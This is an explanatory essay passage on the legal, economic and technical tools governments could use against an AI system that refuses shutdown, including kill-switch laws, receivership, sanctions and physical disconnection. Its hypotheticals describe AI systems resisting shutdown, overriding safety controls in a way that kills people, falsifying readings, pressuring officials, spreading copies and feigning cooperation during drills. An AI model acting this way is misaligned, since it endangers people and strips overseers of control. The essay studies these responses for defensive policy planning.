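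The attacker may be on the territory of a country that did nothing wrong. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, the victim state may use force there without that country's consent if the local government will not or cannot stop the threat. Supporters trace the doctrine to 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship supplying Canadian rebels. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) cites a survey that found ten states using the doctrine explicitly, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Turkey. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected when other states relied on it to bomb Islamic State in Syria, and Mexico says that Article 51 does not support it. Russia relied on the doctrine against Chechen fighters in Georgia in 2002 but rejected it in Syria in 2014.

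Terranova would drop the word "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" doctrine for threats involving AI. She is writing about armed groups that use AI, but her concern also applies to AI acting alone. Very few governments could stop an advanced system, and the poorest would be the least able to, so the doctrine would let strong states bomb weak ones for lacking expertise. Her rule would protect weak states, but it might leave victims with no lawful way to stop an attack from a country whose government had collapsed. Requiring the victim state to offer technical help before using force might be a better limit. The law already points in that direction, because self-defence has to be necessary, and bombing a data centre is not necessary if someone can shut it down.

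### Servers, factory and company in three countries

Suppose the AI system's servers are in Iceland, its factory is in Portugal, and the company that owns both is registered in the Marshall Islands. During a dispute with Portuguese officials, the system overrides the factory's safety controls and releases chlorine gas, killing 300 people.

The factory is on Portuguese territory, so Portugal needs nobody's permission to send in police or soldiers. Doing so would not shut down the system, which runs in Iceland.

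Having the servers on its soil does not make Iceland responsible for the killings. But once Portugal tells Iceland where the servers are, Iceland has to take reasonable steps, such as ordering the data centre to disconnect them. If it does so promptly, Portugal has no reason to use force there. If Iceland refused, it would breach its own duty, and Portugal could respond with countermeasures, such as suspending a trade concession it owed Iceland. Supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine might also allow a strike on the servers, though this is hard to imagine because both countries belong to NATO.

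The case would be harder if the servers were in a district that the government had lost in a civil war. That government would be unable to act, and its failure to do so might not breach any duty. Portugal could lawfully strike under the doctrine as it stands, but not under Terranova's version. The traditional view would also rule out force without the government's consent, since no state was behind the attack. A weak government might well consent, and the choice between these views would then not matter.

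The Marshall Islands has the weakest connection to the deaths but unusual legal power. It could dissolve the company, though that would not stop the servers. Normally, it is also the only country that could bring an international claim on the company's behalf if Portugal seized the factory without compensation. The ICJ applied this rule in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), when it rejected Belgium's claim against Spain over a company registered in Canada but owned mostly by Belgians. The Marshall Islands would not be legally responsible for the killings simply because it had registered the company. Whether it had to check what the company was doing abroad is less clear, because the duty of due diligence has mostly concerned activity on a state's own territory.

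Copies would make cooperation much harder. If the system also ran in 19 other countries, Portugal would need 20 governments to act before the system could move again. Even if each independently had a 95 per cent chance of acting in time, the chance of all 20 doing so would be only about 36 per cent.

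## What could a government do if an AI system refused its orders?

A government would probably go to court first, then use emergency powers, and send in police or soldiers only if those failed. For example, an AI system that operates a city's power station might ignore a court order to hand it over. The station would be easier to target than software that could be running anywhere, because its location is known. But the government would have to consider the city's need for electricity at every step.

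### Court orders

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Judges enforce injunctions through contempt of court, usually by fining the offender for each day of disobedience or jailing the person responsible until she complies. The plant operator's assets exceed its debts by $150 million. Fines of $5 million a day would use that up in 30 days, after which further fines would no longer be a threat.

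Jail has made a person hand over control of a public system, but the plant operator has nobody to jail. In July 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, refused to give his managers the passwords to the city's main computer network. The network kept running, but nobody else could manage it. Police arrested him, and after about a week in jail he gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom.

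If a party ignores a federal court's order to transfer property, the judge can also transfer the title directly or appoint someone else to do what the party refused to do. Legal ownership of the power station could therefore change in an afternoon while the AI system continued to run it.

Receivership is probably the most useful order, because it replaces a company's management without closing the business. A court can appoint a receiver under its general powers or a state statute. Banks, suppliers and customers would normally follow the receiver's instructions once they saw the order, so she could redirect the plant operator's income before anyone entered the site. Britain has a similar procedure for energy companies. When the supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, court-appointed administrators used a government loan and Bulb's own staff to keep serving its customers, who numbered more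 than 1.5 million. The plant operator has no staff, so its receiver would need to bring in engineers and might not have the passwords.

A government can freeze an account only if a bank or another intermediary will obey the order. Some cryptocurrencies have such an intermediary, such as Circle, which issues a digital token worth one dollar and can block it at any address. Nobody can block Bitcoin in the same way if only the AI system has the private key. American federal courts also generally can't freeze a defendant's money just to make sure the defendant can pay damages later, so a regulator or prosecutor acting under a statute that specifically allows a freeze would have a better chance than a private creditor.

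Dissolving the company first would be a mistake. The person winding it up would lack the passwords, just as a receiver would, and would also have a duty to close a business that the city needs.

### Suing the machines

Civil forfeiture, a case against property itself, avoids the need for a human defendant. The old cases against wine casks and fly powder worked this way. A modern federal case has four main steps:

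1. Investigators show a judge probable cause to connect the property with a crime, and seize it.
2. The government notifies anyone who may have an interest in it and publishes a notice.
3. Owners and creditors file claims before a deadline. If nobody does, the government can win by default.
4. If someone does, the government has to prove that the connection is more likely than not.

The AI system cannot file a claim, and the company can file one only through a lawyer whom somebody has authorised. Forfeiture is therefore unusually easy to win against an ownerless company, although the plant operator's creditors would probably object.

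Federal law allows forfeiture only for certain listed offences, and ignoring a civil court order probably doesn't qualify. Threatening to black out a hospital unless the city pays would be extortion, which would give prosecutors a much stronger case for forfeiture.

A government could also win its case and still not get the property. In October 2025 federal prosecutors asked a court to forfeit about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, from an alleged fraud network based in Cambodia. They could expect to collect because the government already held the coins. If the plant operator's AI system had moved its savings to a wallet that only the system could open, the government would, after a judgment, own money it couldn't spend.

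### What Tornado Cash shows about sanctions

Sanctions forbid everyone else to deal with a target. The US Treasury tried this against software in August 2022, when it listed Tornado Cash. Its users pay cryptocurrency into a common pool and later withdraw it to a new address, so outsiders can't easily match the two payments. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that the listing barred Americans from any dealings with Tornado Cash and covered its website and some of its wallet addresses.

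The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which foreigners have an interest. Six users sued, arguing that Tornado Cash's central smart contracts were not property because in 2020 the developers had given up the ability to change them. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the district court disagreed, holding that the contracts were property and that the DAO behind Tornado Cash had an interest in them because it earned revenue from them.

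In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi reversed that ruling on 26 November 2024. The court reasoned that property, in its ordinary meaning, is something a person can own. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that nobody could own these contracts because nobody could stop others from using them. 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) adds that even the people who wrote them could no longer change or remove them. The court accepted that criminals used the service but left it to Congress to update the law.

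Tornado Cash's contracts kept running throughout the sanctions and the prosecution of one of its developers. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and the next month a judge in Texas barred the department from enforcing the original listing. Prosecutors had more success against the developer, Roman Storm, whom a New York jury convicted in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on the charges of money laundering and violating sanctions.

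*Van Loon* would protect very little of the plant operator. The company can own the turbines and the computers that run its AI system, and can keep strangers away from both. Even an agent in a sealed chip runs on hardware that somebody owns. The ruling matters more for whatever the AI system has put on a blockchain, such as an unchangeable program that pays its suppliers.

Sanctions would still help deter suppliers from trading. A refinery that sells to the plant operator has bank accounts and executives that the government can easily target. However, IEEPA would be the wrong statute if neither the company nor its property had a foreign connection. A judge could instead order known suppliers to stop helping the company evade the injunction.

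### Emergency powers

If the courts were too slow, an American president might want to seize the plant by decree. Harry Truman tried something similar during the Korean War. A few hours before a steelworkers' strike planned for 9 April 1952, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman, less than two months after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from a statute or from the Constitution. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures in labour disputes. Being commander in chief didn't let Truman take private property to keep factories open, though Congress could authorise this. In a separate opinion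 that has since become the usual guide, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the president's power is strongest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

Truman's 1952 order to seize the steel mills would have been useless against an AI manager that refused orders. It left the mills' managers in their jobs, and Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer told the company presidents to run the mills for the government. A similar order for a plant run by an AI system would leave that system in charge.

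Several statutes now give the president or his officials some of the power that Truman lacked.

| Law | What it allows | Difficulty at the plant operator |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Makes companies fill defence orders first | The AI system would have to obey |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | Lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces | The forces would need to have ordered something it makes |
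| Federal Power Act | Lets the energy secretary order generators to run, or order protective measures in a grid emergency | It directs operators and supplies nobody to replace them |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Lets the president close wired communications in war or under threat of war | The system can run the station without an outside connection |
| IEEPA | Freezes property in which foreigners have an interest | The company may be entirely American |

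None of these laws was written for a factory whose manager won't leave, so a president would do better to ask Congress for one that is. Britain has shown how fast a legislature can act. In April 2025 the Chinese owner of British Steel was preparing to close the country's last two blast furnaces, which are very hard to restart once they go cold. Parliament met on a Saturday and that day passed a law letting ministers direct the company's steelmaking and enter the site by force if the company disobeyed. Officials then arranged deliveries of raw materials, and the workers kept the furnaces going.

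The European Union leaves most emergencies of this kind to its members. In September 2022 Germany put the local subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, under the trusteeship of its network regulator, using an energy security law it had strengthened that spring. Rosneft kept its shares but lost control of the subsidiaries, and the refineries kept working. Chinese officials face fewer legal limits. An emergency law revised in 2024 lets local governments requisition private property, though they must return it and pay compensation. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the government cut the region off from most of the internet for about ten months.

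Germany and Britain replaced uncooperative owners, whereas the government in the plant operator's case would have to replace the whole workforce.

### Reporting rules and shutdown orders

Most new law on loss of control applies to companies that develop AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. Both require developers to report serious incidents, and officials have proposed shorter deadlines.

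| Rule | Status | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| California's November 2026 plan | Proposal | 48 hours for most incidents, or 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 days if critical infrastructure suffers serious, irreversible disruption; 5 days for a serious security breach, such as a model copying out its own weights; up to 15 days for other harm |

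SB 53's reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles earthquakes and wildfires, so they reach people who know how to manage a crisis. But the reports only provide information, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier version of SB 53 did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required this, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

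Newsom has since moved closer to SB 1047. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends that developers have procedures for shutting down their models, that these be independently checked, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the plan would have several layers of intervention rather than a single switch. OpenAI has been building something similar since the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI system monitoring the reasoning of others.

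The federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

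The plant operator's conduct fits the bill's definition of a serious incident almost perfectly, since the definition includes interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down. But the plant operator would be exempt, because the bill covers only companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and the plant operator sells electricity. Officials could send an order to the developer of its AI model, if that company is large enough, but the developer has no access to a copy in the plant operator's own data centre. The homeland security secretary could change the definition of a covered company by rule, and adding operators of critical infrastructure would be a sensible first change.

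Governments can also restrict a model without a kill switch. Around June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Klaassen and Frazier complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that kill switch proposals leave unclear who may use one, what it turns off and when its use is justified. The British government rejected a legal kill switch in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). That objection is fair for a chatbot but much weaker for an AI system that runs a British power station, because stopping that one copy would solve the local problem.

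### Cutting off the machine

Even a government with every legal power it needs still has to stop the computers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out six increasingly disruptive ways to do this and explains why each could fail. Its scenario is a moderately dangerous system on hardware that investigators can find, which describes the plant operator well.

| Step | Who would act | What would happen at the plant operator |
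|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or user | Easy, because the refusal is public, though the system could falsify its fuel and safety readings |
| Cancel passwords and accounts | Developer or cloud provider | Works only for the accounts that people know about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Fails, because the copy runs on the plant's own computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre's operator | Fails, because the operator is the AI system |
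| Cut the network connections | Telecoms companies | Slows trading and copying, unless the system has a hidden satellite link |
| Cut the grid connection | Electricity company | Blacks out the city and leaves the AI system running |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. They think a court order is the realistic route if private firms won't act, and that disconnection from the grid is a weak last resort. In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. The plant operator poses an extreme version of this problem because its backup is an entire power station.

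A capable system could cause several failures at once. It might send its operators false readings while persuading or threatening the officials who would otherwise order a shutdown.

The government could stop the fuel lorries, but a blockade would hurt the city long before it hurt the AI system. Suppose the station has enough fuel for 20 days at full output, and the data centre uses 5 per cent of that output. If the system cut off the city and supplied only itself, the fuel would last:

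$$\frac{20}{0.05} = 400 \text{ days}$$

Large turbines waste fuel at low output, so the real figure would be lower, but the system could probably still keep running for longer than the city was willing to wait. Solar panels would let it run even longer.

The remaining option is to send in police and engineers, who might find a manual control that stops the turbines in seconds. The AI system could damage the turbines first, so the government would want replacement electricity ready before anyone went in.

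### A system that has spread around the world

None of these steps would be enough if copies of the system were running in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines three options for the United States to act alone and at short notice. It assumes a system that threatens people on a large scale and can survive without human maintenance.

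A government could explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to create electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take about 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then the effect would be uncertain, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and data centres may weaken it more. The explosions could also wreck the electricity grids people depend on. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

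A shutdown of the internet would disrupt hospitals, banks and government, and it probably wouldn't be complete. Many of the companies that run the main routes are outside the United States. Data can also take a huge number of other routes, and a capable AI system might find its own. At best, a shutdown would contain the system, and people would then have to hunt down its copies without the internet.

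The third option is to release other software against the rogue system, to use up the computers it needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, partly because governments could run their software on whole data centres while the rogue system would have to use whatever computers it could get. But nobody has built such software, and to be effective it might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too.

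Vermeer concludes that existing tools would probably not work reliably, and that countries should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. The paper is explicitly preliminary and leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, so it doesn't show that a government would be helpless against a system confined to one site. It does give governments good reason to act before the system spreads.

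Officials would also need to know what they were facing. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior American officials advising the president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that a key need was to work out who was responsible, because this affected how participants could respond internationally.

### Negotiating with the AI system

If force might wreck a power station run by an AI system, a government may prefer to bargain. Both sides would gain if the station kept supplying electricity. The government could offer fuel, a court hearing, or a promise to store the system's weights instead of deleting them. The system could offer its passwords, an orderly handover and a list of its other copies.

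Neither side could easily trust the other to keep an agreement. Once engineers controlled the station, nothing would force the government to keep its word. The AI system couldn't sue, a later government could change its mind, and courts generally don't enforce agreements that one side obtained by threats. The government couldn't tell whether the system had kept a copy elsewhere or left itself a way back into the controls.

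Making the exchange in small steps would help. If the two sides split a $50 million exchange into ten equal parts, neither could gain more than about $5 million by cheating on any one part. The system might hand over the factory first, then one turbine at a time, while an outside body such as a university stored the system's weights. The last step would remain difficult because the system would have no leverage after it. The trade model has the same weakness when both sides know which round is the last.

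Talking to the system is also risky because it gives the system regular access to the officials who would have to order a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deceive or pressure such officials. A negotiator with no power to make decisions would be safer.

Leverage may matter more than trust. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical AI system that flees its developer because it thinks designing its own successor would be too risky, and discusses kill switches as leverage over it. A government that can actually shut a system down can also bargain with it by offering to leave it running. In the plant operator's case, that leverage depends on whether the city can manage without the station.

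#### Would a deal encourage others?

Suppose that giving the AI system what it wants costs the government $200 million, while closing the plant costs $480 million, as it did in the earlier example with reserves and a quick replacement. Paying seems to save $280 million. But if other AI-run companies copy the tactic and each costs another $200 million, the saving disappears once there are more than 1.4 imitators on average:

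$$\frac{480 - 200}{200} = 1.4$$

Imitation could be especially likely among AI systems because hundreds of plants might run on the same model, and whatever led one copy to refuse might lead the others to refuse too.

Evidence on whether refusing concessions deters human kidnappers is mixed. Patrick Brandt and two other scholars estimated in 2016 that countries which made concessions to terrorist kidnappers suffered more kidnappings afterwards. In 2018 Brian Jenkins of RAND found little evidence that America's no-concessions policy had deterred kidnappings of Americans. An AI system would probably pay closer attention to such policies than most kidnappers do, which makes a consistent policy more valuable.

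A government can avoid rewarding defiance by giving obedient systems the same terms as defiant ones. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly do this by requiring a company to preserve a system's weights when carrying out an order. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. If every system expects its weights to be kept, none gains that protection by refusing an order. Granting a system fuel, money or continued control of a power station would still reward defiance, because it would get them only by refusing orders.

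### Preparing before a refusal

The government's options depend mostly on how it prepared. Spare capacity is expensive but protects the city even if the AI system wrecks the station. Keeping staff who can run the station by hand costs much less.

In the earlier example, closing the plant for 180 days cost $3.6 billion. If a trained crew could take over the existing station and restart it within 10 days, the cost would fall to $200 million. Sixty engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost $12 million, so they would pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a refusal were above:

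$$\frac{\$12 \text{ million}}{\$3{,}400 \text{ million}} \approx 0.35 \text{ per cent}$$

If the AI system would wreck the station half the time, the figure doubles to 0.7 per cent, still far below the 5 per cent at which the reserve power station paid for itself.

Manual operation has restored power to a grid before. In December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent workers to the substations to switch it back on by hand, and most customers had electricity within about six hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual switches and the companies employed people who knew where to find them.

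The station also needs a shutdown mechanism that software can't block. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that refineries and chemical plants already have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. Engineers usually keep these separate from the ordinary controls, but the separation is easy to lose. In 2017 hackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key to prevent changes to their programs, but somebody had left it in the wrong position. At the station, a human inspector should hold the key.

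Feldgoise and colleagues add that officials need to match an incident with the least disruptive way to stop it, and know who controls that method. For a single site, this could be a one-page list of the people who can stop the turbines, disconnect the data cables, block the bank accounts and turn back the fuel lorries. A judge could also agree in advance who would serve as receiver. Customers need plans too, and McEachran (2026) gives similar advice to organisations that rely on AI in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. The city's hospital, for example, would need generators and enough fuel to last until the crew restarted the station.

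The city should test all this while the AI system still obeys. It could make the operating permit depend on a yearly drill, in which the crew disconnects the AI system and runs the station by hand for a weekend in spring, when demand is low. The drill would show whether the crew could run the station. A successful drill would be weak evidence of the AI system's intentions, because a system that planned to refuse later might cooperate to avoid suspicion.
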